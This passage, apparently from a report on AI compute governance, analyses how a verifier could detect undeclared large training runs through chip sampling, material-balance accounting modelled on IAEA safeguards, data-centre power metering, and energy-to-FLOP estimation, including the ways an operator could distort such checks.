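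Several operators could also pool their chips, so that each contributed only a small share of its fleet. Shavit proposes treating all operators as one fleet and sampling from the world's stock. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

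### Where to take the sample

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, so they need fast links and usually sit close together. This clustering affects samples organised by location. If the fleet occupies ten equal halls and the inspectors examine 34 servers in one of them, they will probably miss a run that fills another. Clustering doesn't affect a simple random sample of the fleet's servers, because each server chosen has the same chance of belonging to the run wherever the run is.

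Sampling servers from every hall is never worse than sampling the same number from the whole fleet, and it is better when the run is concentrated. In the worked example, each hall would hold 10,000 accelerators, so a run on 12,900 neighbouring accelerators would fill one hall and spread into a second. Taking one server from each of the ten halls would be certain to include part of the run, whereas choosing ten servers at random from the whole fleet would include part of it 75% of the time. If the operator had spread the run evenly over all ten halls, both methods would have a 75% chance of including part of it.

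The halls should be defined by physical location. On Alps, engineers could move machines into the Apertus partition by changing software labels, so a sample organised by partition name could miss machines that were reassigned during the period.

Dividing the fleet in the same way also improves the balance. Across the million-accelerator fleet, a 5% error was too large to rule out a 10^26 run. Suppose the fleet occupies 50 halls of 20,000 accelerators each, and the verifier calculates a balance for each hall. A run in a single hall would take 64% of its capacity, far more than the 5% error. To stay within the error in every hall, the run would have to be spread over at least 13 halls. The verifier could then look for heavy traffic between halls, which is easier to monitor than the work of a million chips.

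### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. As Shavit points out, the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how the operator arranges them. The IAEA, the agency that inspects such plants, sets out its accounting methods in the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Its central quantity is "material unaccounted for", calculated for a defined area and period:

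Material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

If the material consists of countable items, such as the fuel assemblies in most reactors, the result should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, such as a mistake in the accounts. In plants that process powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects a difference, because measurements are inexact and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. It therefore tests whether measurement error could explain the difference. For a complete balance, it expects a standard deviation of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 0.3% at plants that make uranium into fuel and 1% at plants that recover plutonium from used fuel.

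In nuclear safeguards, the counterpart of a training-compute threshold is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. In a large plant, a small percentage error can exceed this amount, just as it can exceed the compute threshold in a large fleet. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation of its material balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

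Suppose the errors in a fleet's records follow a normal distribution, and the verifier accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants a 95% chance of noticing the run. The run must then be at least 3.3 times the standard deviation of those errors. To meet this standard in the two worked examples, even with full coverage, the standard deviation could be no more than 3.9% of capacity for the fleet of 100,000 accelerators and 0.39% for the fleet of a million. The second figure is close to the precision that the IAEA expects of a uranium fuel plant.

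The IAEA supplements the balance in ways that would also suit data centres. It can divide a plant into several areas with separate accounts, and it uses seals and cameras as well as measurements. It also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts. Spreading an undeclared run over 290 days is equivalent to protracted diversion.

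The analogy fails at the last term of the equation, because computation leaves no stock to weigh. An inspector can recount chips at any time, like fuel assemblies, but cannot measure an hour of a chip's time once it has passed. Only records can show whether the chip spent that hour training a model, answering customers' questions or doing nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, but notes that chips are where the process happens, not the material that goes through it.

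A gap in the records is therefore permanent. If monitoring of the whole 100,000-accelerator fleet failed for 12 days, the operator could have completed a 10^26 run in that time. Inspecting the chips later could not show whether it had, whereas a nuclear plant that loses its records can still measure its remaining material.

The trained model remains after the run, but an operator can copy or move the file, and a verifier cannot tell from its size how much computation produced it. The threshold is also less stable than a significant quantity. Shavit notes that as training methods become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so catching runs of a given capability takes more inspections. The remainder that a verifier could tolerate in the balance would therefore shrink each year, even if the fleet stayed the same size.

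Compute is still easier to account for than most of what goes into an AI model. Baker and colleagues compare it with data, algorithms, researchers, electricity and water, and find it unusual because it is both fairly specialised and physically large. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, while electricity and water have many other uses.

### How much uncertainty is acceptable

A verifier can use these formulas to calculate what it can exclude at a given level of coverage, error and sampling, but they don't determine how small a run it must be able to exclude or how certain it has to be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the difference with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections on each other's territory.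 The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than seismological findings. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

Governments would have to make the same kind of judgement about training runs. Daley lists some of the decisions: how large an undeclared run the monitoring must detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to count a run split across several sites. Measurement error limits the reasonable answers, since no government can demand accuracy to within 1% from a method with 10% error. Within those limits, opponents of an agreement can cite every conceivable way of cheating as a reason to reject it, and supporters can stress how difficult and risky cheating would be. Daley says this happened with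 the test ban, when the two camps made opposite assumptions about how easily a state could muffle an explosion in an underground cavity.

The probability of detection needed to deter an operator also depends on what it would lose if caught. If G is the gain from a successful hidden run and L is the loss on discovery, a purely calculating operator would hold back when the probability of detection exceeded G ÷ (G + L). If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 25%. A company that risks its licence and its customers might be in that position. But a state that expected a hidden run to give it a lasting military advantage could value the gain so highly that even a 95% chance of detection would not deter it. Daley argues that in a race for such an advantage, the leading state may have no interest in monitoring.

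More coverage can also expose sensitive information about the party under inspection. Daley points out that records of chip use can reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A state that fears this will restrict access, which increases the unmonitored capacity, and the other side will then ask for more access. False alarms add to the strain because each one has to be investigated. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first and investigating the site or activity more closely only if doubts remain.

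A verifier can reduce the remainder without extending coverage by getting better records, but those may be the records an operator most wants to protect. In the 100,000-accelerator example, raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes 12 more server inspections. The two governments would have to negotiate whether the extra assurance justifies 12 more visits to a rival's data centres.

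## What meters record in operating data centres

Operators of large data centres already meter much of their equipment, mainly to keep circuit breakers from tripping. A verifier with access to these meters would start with high coverage, but would need to know what each reading includes and how large its error is. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the power supply of a 150 MW Meta site that holds about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators.

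### From the switchboard to the rack

The site has five buildings with four halls each. Three main switchboards supply each hall, making 60 in total, each rated at about 3 MW. They feed smaller switchboards, which feed distribution panels rated at up to 197.5 kW, and the panels supply the racks. A compute rack holds 36 accelerators and is allowed 49.2 kW in Meta's plan, so a panel can supply three compute racks with some room for other equipment.

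| Meter | Power | Accelerators behind it | What the reading includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main switchboard | about 3 MW | about 1,400 | Compute racks, network, storage, support servers and cooling |
| Distribution panel | up to 197.5 kW | about 110 | A few racks of mixed types, with the cooling units beside them |
| Rack power supplies | 49.2 kW planned | 36 | Accelerators, processors, switches, network cards, fans and conversion losses |

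The accelerator counts for the switchboard and the panel are averages. Meta mixes compute racks with network, storage and cooling racks, and the mix varies. More than half of the main switchboards have at least 160 kW of planned capacity to spare, while 13% have less than 50 kW. Two meters with the same reading can therefore have different numbers of accelerators behind them, and a verifier needs a checked plan of the racks to interpret the readings. Adding up ratings doesn't help, because the panels under a switchboard can have a higher combined rating than the switchboard.

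The 150 MW figure matches 60 switchboards at 2.5 MW each, the amount Meta used to assume for computing equipment. For this site, the planners allowed 2.7 MW per switchboard for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling, or 180 MW in all. An operator could honestly describe such a site as 150 MW while its switchboard meters showed a fifth more.

### How much of the power reaches the accelerators

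The table below applies Meta's planning figures to 83,000 accelerators, each with a power limit of 960 W. The figures are allowances, not meter readings, and exclude a separate 10 MW that the plan lists as "region turn-up power".

| Use | Planned power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their memory | 80 MW | 50% |
| Everything else in the compute racks | 35 MW | 22% |
| Network between the racks | 13 MW | 8% |
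| Support servers and storage | 11 MW | 7% |
| Cooling units beside the racks | 3 MW | 2% |
| Building cooling | 18 MW | 11% |

Ardestani and colleagues say that accelerators typically take more than 70% of a rack's power. That figure seems to divide the accelerators' full power allowance by a rack total that Meta had already reduced by about a tenth because components rarely peak together. Without the reduction, the accelerators' share is 62%. The switches that link them take another 17%.

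Only about half of the power goes to the accelerators, so a verifier working from a switchboard reading has to estimate the other half and subtract it. If that estimate is 10% too high, the accelerators appear to have drawn 8 MW less than they did, which is the full power allowance for about 8,300 chips.

Cooling is the part of a data centre's power use that changes most with the weather. Meta's readings from one main switchboard over the first ten months of 2025 rose in summer, and for short periods cooling took more power than the planners had expected. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect at Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's power to the computing equipment's power, averaged 1.11 over 2020 but 1.22 in summer. It reached 1.3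 in February, when maintenance on the cooling towers forced the plant to rely on chilled water. A verifier who applied the yearly average to a summer reading of the facility's power would overestimate the computing equipment's power by 10%.

The operator normally supplies this ratio. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) estimated it at 1.3 for their own data centre at EPFL, and *Green 500*, their paper, lists it among the figures that outsiders can't check. Meters on the distribution panels reduce the problem because they leave out most of the building's cooling.

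Comparing meters at different levels can also show whether the panel meters cover all the equipment. According to *Power Modeling for Effective Datacenter Planning and Compute Management* (2021), Google meters every distribution unit in its data centres, and a campus's total power equals the sum of their readings plus a few percent for loads such as office air conditioning. A larger gap between the total and the sum would suggest that some equipment has no meter. The check works only if the site total is right, and a utility meter does not record power that the operator generates on site.

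Isolating one machine's power use is harder in a shared building. *First Experiences With Validating and Using the Cray Power Management Database Tool* (2014) describes how power was supplied to Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer. Four distribution units supplied the compute cabinets, three others supplied the fans and cooling pumps, and the file system had its own supply in another rack. A meter on the compute cabinets alone would have missed the power used by the fans, pumps and file system.

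### Errors in the rack readings

Each rack at the Meta site has power supplies with a built-in metering chip. The chip sends a reading every tenth of a second, a processor averages these over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. This covers every rack, but the readings are too high. Ardestani and colleagues found this by comparing them with measurements from an oscilloscope on a rack's input and from sensors on panels that supplied only compute racks and their cooling units. They think the likely causes are differences in averaging and a deliberate safety margin, since a reading that was too low could lead to an overload.

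Oscilloscopes and panel sensors are more accurate than the rack readings but could not replace them, because oscilloscopes are too intrusive to install everywhere and a panel sensor measures several racks together. Meta therefore corrected the rack readings by using the 70th percentile of each minute's values (the level that 70% of them fall below) instead of the maximum. Of the statistics the team tried, the 70th percentile came closest to the panel sensors' readings.

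A verifier should test this correction before adopting it, because its effect depends on how much the load fluctuates. If a rack drew constant power, the 70th percentile would equal the maximum and the correction would do nothing. Meta also fitted it to the highest readings from the panel sensors because the aim was to avoid overloads, but energy use has to be estimated from average power.

Summit had a similar error. Shin and colleagues added up the sensor readings from Summit's 4,626 servers and found that the totals were on average 11% higher than the readings from the meters on the main switchboards. The gap was nearly constant at each switchboard but differed from one switchboard to another. A constant gap is easy to correct once somebody has measured it with a better instrument.

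At EPFL, the rack-level readings were lower than those from separate meters. Richart and colleagues measured Kuma, a cluster of NVIDIA H100s, with the distribution units in its racks in 2024 and with separate power meters in 2025. On the same benchmark and at the same chip power limit, average power was 274 kW in 2024 and 292 kW in 2025. Part of the difference came from fans and network equipment that only the separate meters covered, and part from noise and sampling in the rack units. The team had also updated the cluster's software between the two measurements, and the cluster's supplier had repaired some of the accelerators. The three sites therefore don't support a single correction factor that a verifier could apply everywhere.

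With an uncorrected measurement error of 11%, a compute balance would need 97.9% coverage to exclude a run of 10^26 FLOP from the fleet of 100,000 accelerators, compared with 87.1% if measurements were perfect. The higher figure still assumes that the verifier can convert power into operations without further error.

The interval between readings matters less for total energy, since a meter that samples continuously records the same total whether it reports every second or every five minutes. Meta polls critical equipment as often as every three seconds, and its power-control software, Dimmer, averages one-second readings over seven seconds. The team chose seven seconds based on the overloads that circuit breakers can tolerate. A main switchboard can tolerate a 20% overload for about 45 seconds, so Dimmer can ignore brief spikes. However, averaging removes rapid fluctuations that could help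 identify training.

Separate meters also need a common clock. The four meters on Kuma were of three types and had no access to a network time server, and two ran about two seconds behind the others. Richart and colleagues aligned the records afterwards by matching small changes in the frequency of the mains supply, which are identical on every circuit. A verifier could use the same technique if it wanted to keep its meters off the operator's network.

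### Why power does not convert to operations at a fixed rate

An operator can set a power limit on each accelerator, and the limit affects how much work the chip does per joule. In Meta's simulations of large training runs, lowering the GB200's limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W cut performance by 5% and power by 17%, so the chip did 14% more work per joule. At 900 W, performance was 12% lower and power 25% lower than at 1,200 W, so the chip did 17% more work per joule.

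The effect was larger on the Kuma cluster, where 320 H100s ran the same benchmark. Lowering the power limit per GPU from 700 W to 500 W slowed the cluster by 2% and cut its power by 23%. It therefore performed 26% more operations per joule with the same chips and program.

The power limit can also change during a run. Meta planned for 960 W per accelerator and raised the limit to 1,020 W after measuring real consumption. Dimmer lowers the limit when a switchboard or panel reaches about 97% of its capacity. In one test, chips running other jobs kept their lower limit for six minutes after a one-minute surge in high-priority work. The total energy on a facility meter doesn't show these changes, so a verifier would need a log of the limit settings.

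The type of chip makes a bigger difference. Meta's planners expected 150 MW of GB200s at 960 W to do 1.9 times as much training as 150 MW of H100s. If the verifier's inventory lists the wrong generation, its estimate of operations could be wrong by nearly a factor of two even with perfect meters.

Some power also goes to calculations that don't contribute to any model. In large training runs, the chips tend to compute together and then wait together while they exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls. These swings can disturb the grid and damage equipment. Meta's solution is software that fills the waiting periods with dummy calculations. These can draw nearly 800 W per accelerator, or 78% of the 1,020 W limit, and slow the real work by less than 3%. In a test on a site-sized cluster, the software removed the swings caused by training. The dummy calculations count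 as hardware operations but not as model operations.

While this software is running, a verifier can't use low power readings to identify idle time and subtract it from the unexplained remainder. If all 83,000 accelerators ran only dummy calculations, they could draw up to 66 MW. Only software records can show how much of a site's energy went to dummy calculations.

### Metering part of a machine

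Many supercomputing centres can't meter a whole machine, so they have had to agree on how much metering is enough. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by operations per second per watt on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations. The submission rules from TOP500 (2026), the project behind the list, fix the number of operations for a problem of a given size and exclude methods that use fewer or less precise operations. Since the computation is known, the main difficulty is measuring the power. For a verifier of training compute, the main difficulty is establishing how much computation was done.

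Even under these conditions, similar machines get different results. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) lists the top ten at 66 to 73 billion operations per second per watt. The first three have the same architecture, yet the first is nearly 6% more efficient than the third.

The measurement rules come from the Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group, a network of people from government, industry and universities. The group's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three levels of measurement quality.

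| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute servers metered | The largest of one tenth, 15 servers or 2 kW; or any part drawing at least 40 kW | The largest of one eighth, 15 servers or 10 kW | All |
| Other equipment | Network metered or estimated | All equipment in use metered or estimated | All equipment in use metered |
| Period | Main computation | Whole run | Whole run, as a continuous energy total |
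| Meter error | Up to 5% | Up to 2% | Up to 1% |

At Levels 1 and 2, the operator scales the reading up to the whole machine. The 40 kW option would be very weak for a large AI site, because a single compute rack at Meta's site draws more than that, and the site has about 2,300 of them.

Under the Green500's rules, if a meter covers equipment that the benchmark doesn't use, the operator may not subtract an estimate of that equipment's power afterwards. This prevents operators from making their machines look more efficient than they are. A verifier could apply the same rule to get an upper bound on training power, by treating all the metered power as if it had gone to training.

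The other rule lets a site use less accurate meters if it has several of them, each covering an equal share of the machine. Nine meters with 3% error count as one meter with 1% error (3% divided by the square root of nine). The rule assumes independent errors, so it would not suit Meta's rack sensors, which all overstate power.

### How the rules became stricter

Level 1 used to require power readings from only 1/64 of the servers, during a fifth of the main computation. Of 267 submissions for the November 2014 list, 233 used derived figures instead of measurements, 28 used Level 1 and six used a higher level. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) examined how misleading partial readings could be.

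Timing was the larger problem. Linpack has less work to do towards the end of a run, and on machines with GPUs the power falls sharply. Piz Daint averaged 874 kW in the first fifth of the main computation and 698 kW in the last. An operator could improve its ranking by choosing when to measure. In 2013, this reduced the reported power of TSUBAME-KFC, a Japanese cluster, by 10.9%. Scogland and colleagues recommended metering the entire main computation, and the rules now require it.

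They also measured how much power varied between servers doing the same work. Across six systems, the standard deviation was between 1.5% and 2.8% of the average. Based on this, they calculated how many servers an operator has to meter:

n₀ = (z × s ÷ d)²

n = n₀ × N ÷ (n₀ + N − 1)

Here s is the standard deviation as a share of the average, d is the acceptable error, N is the number of servers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The second line reduces the sample slightly because the number of servers is finite. With s at 3% and d at 1%, a fleet of 12,500 servers needs a sample of 35. The table gives the sampling error for a fleet of that size and excludes any meter error.

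| Servers metered at random | Error if servers vary by 2% | Error if servers vary by 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 35 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 137 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The error depends much more on the number of servers metered than on the fraction of the machine they represent. If servers vary by 2%, the old rule's sample of four from a 210-server machine gives an error of 3.2%, while its sample of 292 from an 18,688-server machine gives an error of 0.2%. Scogland and colleagues recommended metering at least 16 servers or 10% of the machine, whichever was more, and the current Level 1 is close to that.

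These small samples are enough only because every server is doing the same work. Scogland and colleagues warn that the formula fails for uneven workloads, which are normal in a commercial data centre. Suppose 12.9% of the 12,500 servers train a model at full power while the rest answer customers' questions at 60%. The standard deviation of server power is then about 21% of the average, and estimating total power to within 1% requires metering about 1,440 servers instead of 35.

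Extrapolation doesn't increase coverage either. It can contradict a declaration, for example if a random sample of servers was drawing full power but the operator says most of the fleet was idle. But it only estimates the unmetered servers' total consumption, and the verifier still has no record of what any of them did.

### Why the operator should not choose the subset

The working group's rules require a random choice of servers or racks. They forbid operators from seeking out low-consumption components and metering only those, or from swapping such components into the metered part.

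Operators can often tell which components are unusual. *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling work in GPU clusters, reports that slow GPUs stay slow over time. *PRISM* (2025) reports differences of 1.6% to 14% on a standard matrix calculation across more than 20,000 GPUs in production clusters. At EPFL, Richart and colleagues ran Linpack 40 times on each server and found several that slowed down after two or three runs because of defective thermal pads. Scogland and colleagues note that operators can use software to look for chips that need a lower voltage. They also found that fan speed can change a server's power consumption by more than 100 W, a larger effect than the differences between the chips.

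If consumption varies by 3% between servers and the operator meters the tenth that consumes the least, the extrapolated total will be about 5.3% too low. Metering a random tenth of a 12,500-server fleet would give a total within 0.2% of the true value. Both samples contain 1,250 servers, so a verifier who knows only the sample size can't tell which one the operator used.

An operator that meters only some of its servers may also choose them in good faith. The German cluster L-CSC took first place in the November 2014 list with power readings from only two servers, as *The L-CSC cluster* (2017) describes. The team lacked the equipment to meter more. It tested several servers individually, found that their efficiency varied by about 1.2%, and used two with middling power consumption. The best of the seven results it published is 1.7% above the average, so picking the most efficient servers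 would have gained little. Readers can calculate this only because the team published the results for the other servers.

In a check on training compute, the operator's choice of where to run each job could distort the results far more than differences between chips, which amount to a few percent. An operator that knows which servers have meters can run undeclared work on the others, and the metered servers will show nothing unusual. Choosing the metered servers at random doesn't prevent this if the operator can find out which ones they are.

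The safer arrangement is to meter every panel and let the verifier decide afterwards which records to examine. Google's data centres already have meters on every distribution unit, and Meta's panels have sensors, so new equipment would not be the main cost. But the operator controls those sensors, so a verifier would want to test them with its own instruments. Meta's site has enough compute racks for roughly 770 panels. If the sensors' errors varied by 3% from panel to panel, testing 34 randomly chosen panels would be enough to estimate the average error to within 1 percentage point.

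## Measured limits on inferring computation from energy

A verifier that knows exactly how much energy a group of accelerators used still has to convert joules into operations. The conversion can be accurate to about 10% for ordinary training on chips the verifier has calibrated. If the verifier can't assume the training was ordinary, the same energy could correspond to very different amounts of computation.

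### Estimates for ordinary training

A 2026 experiment tested the conversion on a workstation with two NVIDIA V100s, an older accelerator that developers once used to train leading models. Two V100s are too small to train a large language model, so the experimenter wrote a program that imitates training by running the usual steps on random tokens. The program had 91 configurations, which varied settings such as model size, context length and batch size (the number of text sequences processed in each step). The experimenter dropped three that kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time and ran the other 88 ten times each.

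A standard software tool supplied the true number of operations, which it calculated from the dimensions of every matrix multiplication. The estimator had no access to the training code. It used the chips' own readings of power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips, in a simple formula:

Estimated FLOP = (energy above idle − overhead − energy for moving data) ÷ energy per operation

The overhead is the fixed extra power that any job adds, multiplied by the job's duration. The experimenter calibrated the constants by fitting them to a random two thirds of the configurations, then tested the formula on the remaining third. The experimenter repeated this with 200 random splits, so every configuration was tested with constants fitted to other configurations.

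The linear formula had a median error of 15.1%, which fell to 12.9% without the memory and traffic readings. A small neural network that used all three signals, along with the duration and various ratios, had a median error of 10.4%. That is well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows in self-reports, though half of the configurations had larger errors.

*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, an earlier test by the same experimenter, used a single small computer board and 21 configurations. Its mean error was 4.5%, but 59% of the random splits had at least one configuration that was off by more than 10%. A mean can't be compared directly with a median, but accuracy seems lower on the larger machine, which also ran a wider range of configurations.

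Both tests relied on telemetry. The power readings came from sensors on the board or the chips, and the monitoring program used the chips' reported activity to decide when a job had started and ended. A facility meter doesn't provide board-level or chip-level power readings, or data on chip activity.

The experimenter also ran workloads designed to mislead the V100 estimators, without changing the estimators' constants. These workloads could use up to twice the normal GPU-hours. In the most effective case, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. That undercount would make a run of 10^25 FLOP look like 5.9 × 10^24. The neural network had been the most accurate estimator on ordinary training, but its error rose the most. The same person designed the estimators and the misleading workloads, and tried only a few kinds of workload, so larger undercounts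 may be possible.

### Efficient and inefficient runs

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, studied the opposite problem, predicting power from utilisation. They did almost 3,000 training runs on six types of accelerator, one chip at a time. A straight line fitted to each type predicted power with an average error of around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size reduced the error to around 1%, about the same as the variation between repeated measurements. They calculated these errors on the same runs used to fit the lines, so errors on new runs could be larger.

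Inferring computation from power magnifies the error. On NVIDIA's A100, the single line had an average error of 11%, which is 34 W at 307 W. Power rose by about 4.5 W for each percentage point of utilisation, so a 34 W error corresponds to about 7.5 percentage points. The runs that drew 307 W had an average utilisation of 28.1%, so the estimate of computation could be wrong by more than a quarter.

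Those runs had a batch size of 128. With a batch size of 1, the A100 drew 189 W at a utilisation of 0.4%. The larger batch achieved about 70 times the utilisation while drawing 1.6 times the power. With very small batches, a chip spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, which uses power but adds little to the operation count.

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a whole training run in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. They trained the same image-classification network twice on a server with eight H100s, making 200 passes through the data each time, so both runs mathematically required the same number of operations.

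| Batch size | Duration | Median power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 images | 26.8 hours | 4.68 kW | 123 kWh |
| 4,096 images | 5.3 hours | 6.26 kW | 30 kWh |

A verifier who applied the second run's energy per operation to the first would overestimate the first run's model operations by a factor of four. Subtracting the idle server's draw of 1.86 kW throughout would not help much, because the remaining 73 kWh and 20 kWh still differ by a factor of 3.6.

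### Why energy per operation varies

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is what the chip draws regardless of how much arithmetic it does. The energy per operation comes from the standard formula for digital circuits:

Energy per operation = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations completed per cycle and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed cancels out because a faster clock raises power and the rate of work in the same proportion. It matters only indirectly, since higher speeds need a higher voltage.

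To measure how much these quantities vary in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 ways, combining five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six sets of data values. The table gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest energy per operation when only one factor changes.

| Factor | Reason for the effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers use more circuitry, and the chip completes fewer operations per cycle | 13.5 |
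| Data values | A circuit uses energy when a bit changes, and some data change more bits than others | 1.88 |
| Memory traffic | Numbers stored further from the arithmetic units pass through more circuits | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 (assumed) |

Across the 60 combinations, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, 10^-12 joules), a factor of 25. The lowest figure was for 8-bit integers and the highest was for 32-bit numbers. Memory traffic had little effect because this calculation does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect for work that depends more on memory. They could not control the clock on this machine, so the voltage figure assumes that voltage varies by 10% in either direction.

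Other measurements confirm that data values affect power draw. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, observed power differences of up to 67% on an A100 for the same multiplication at the same size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this evidence, adds that the higher-power case was about 4% slower. That case therefore used about 74% more energy per operation. The review also cites a separate study in which changing the data altered power by nearly 40%.

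A verifier can learn the number format from software records, but a power meter registers only the combined effect of all four factors.

### The largest computation a power record cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues use these ranges to calculate β, the largest number of undeclared hardware operations that a power record can't exclude. They express β as a share of the operations the chip could have performed over the same period at its rated peak in the declared number format. They assume that the verifier has a perfect meter and has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared format.

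Undeclared work adds to the energy total, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work could have used. If the declared work actually used less than this maximum, the difference could have paid for other operations. Those operations would also have needed time on the chip, so there are two limits, and β is the smaller one:

β = the smaller of the energy limit and the spare-capacity limit

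Energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP ÷ F] ÷ r_extra

Spare-capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the declared work as a share of the chip's capacity. The other symbols, with their values for an A100 doing declared work in a 16-bit format, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_high | Highest energy per declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
| r_low | Lowest energy per declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
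| r_extra | Lowest energy per additional operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP | Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 W |
| F | Rated peak for the declared format | 312 × 10^12 per second |
| γ | Peak for undeclared work divided by F | 2 |

The overhead is uncertain because an idle chip's power draw varies. The idle A100 drew 62.9 W before any program had loaded and 96.2 W right after heavy work. Kimpson and colleagues widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for error in the chip's energy counter.

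The energy used by additional operations was measured by inserting different amounts of extra work into otherwise identical ten-second periods. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ per 8-bit operation, and the analysis used the lower statistical limit of 0.51 pJ. The figure is low partly because the chip draws its overhead power regardless, so an extra operation adds only the energy of its own arithmetic.

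At its rated peak, the chip could do 1.12 × 10^18 operations per hour in the declared format, so if h = 0.42, the declared work for one hour is 4.7 × 10^17 operations. At 1.10 to 2.19 pJ each, these used between 519,000 and 1,033,000 joules, a range of 514,000. Overhead adds another 148,000 joules of uncertainty. The total of 662,000 joules is enough for 1.30 × 10^18 additional 8-bit operations at 0.51 pJ each. The chip also had 58% of the hour free, which is enough time to do them at the higher 8-bit peak rate. Dividing 1.30 × 10^18 by the hourly capacity of 1.12 × 10^18 in the declared format gives β = 1.16.

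The result can exceed 1 because the A100's rated peak is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers. The next table gives β for other amounts of declared work.

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy limit | Spare-capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | **1.16** |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
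| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work makes the energy total harder to interpret but leaves less time for other work. Ordinary training is close to the worst case for this tradeoff. Apertus ran at 33% of peak at full speed, and Baker and colleagues treat 50% of peak as common, which gives β = 1.00.

### How realistic the worst case is

Several features of the calculation raise the figure of 1.16. The formula sets every uncertain quantity at its least favourable value, and there may be no single workload that combines them all. It also uses rated peak speeds. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues actually reached, γ falls from 2 to 1.25 and β falls to 0.91. The energy figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful.

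Kimpson and colleagues tested how much of the uncertainty was physically attainable by comparing pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair contained the same declared work and passed the same energy test, but one also performed extra operations. The largest extra amount was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a declared share of 21.6%, where the formula gives 0.72. They therefore place the real worst case between 0.41 and 1.16 for a verifier that knows only the power and the declared format.

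The upper figure could still be too low. The clock speed stayed within 3% of one value during the energy measurements of the declared work, but an operator can normally change it. A wider range of speeds, and therefore of voltages, would widen the range of energy per operation.

### Further information that reduces the uncertainty

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated β for a verifier that knows or assumes more. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it. The last column applies if the verifier knows that any undeclared work used a 16-bit format.

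| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | β if undeclared work is 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact power and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Clock speed and memory use, and the energy of the declared work from re-execution | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as a measured language-model layer | 0.071 | |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | |

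The 16-bit column may be more relevant to hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues argue that 8-bit integers are impractical for training a frontier model, so a verifier might reasonably exclude them. That assumption is weaker for newer chips that support other 8-bit formats, such as the one the Apertus team tried.

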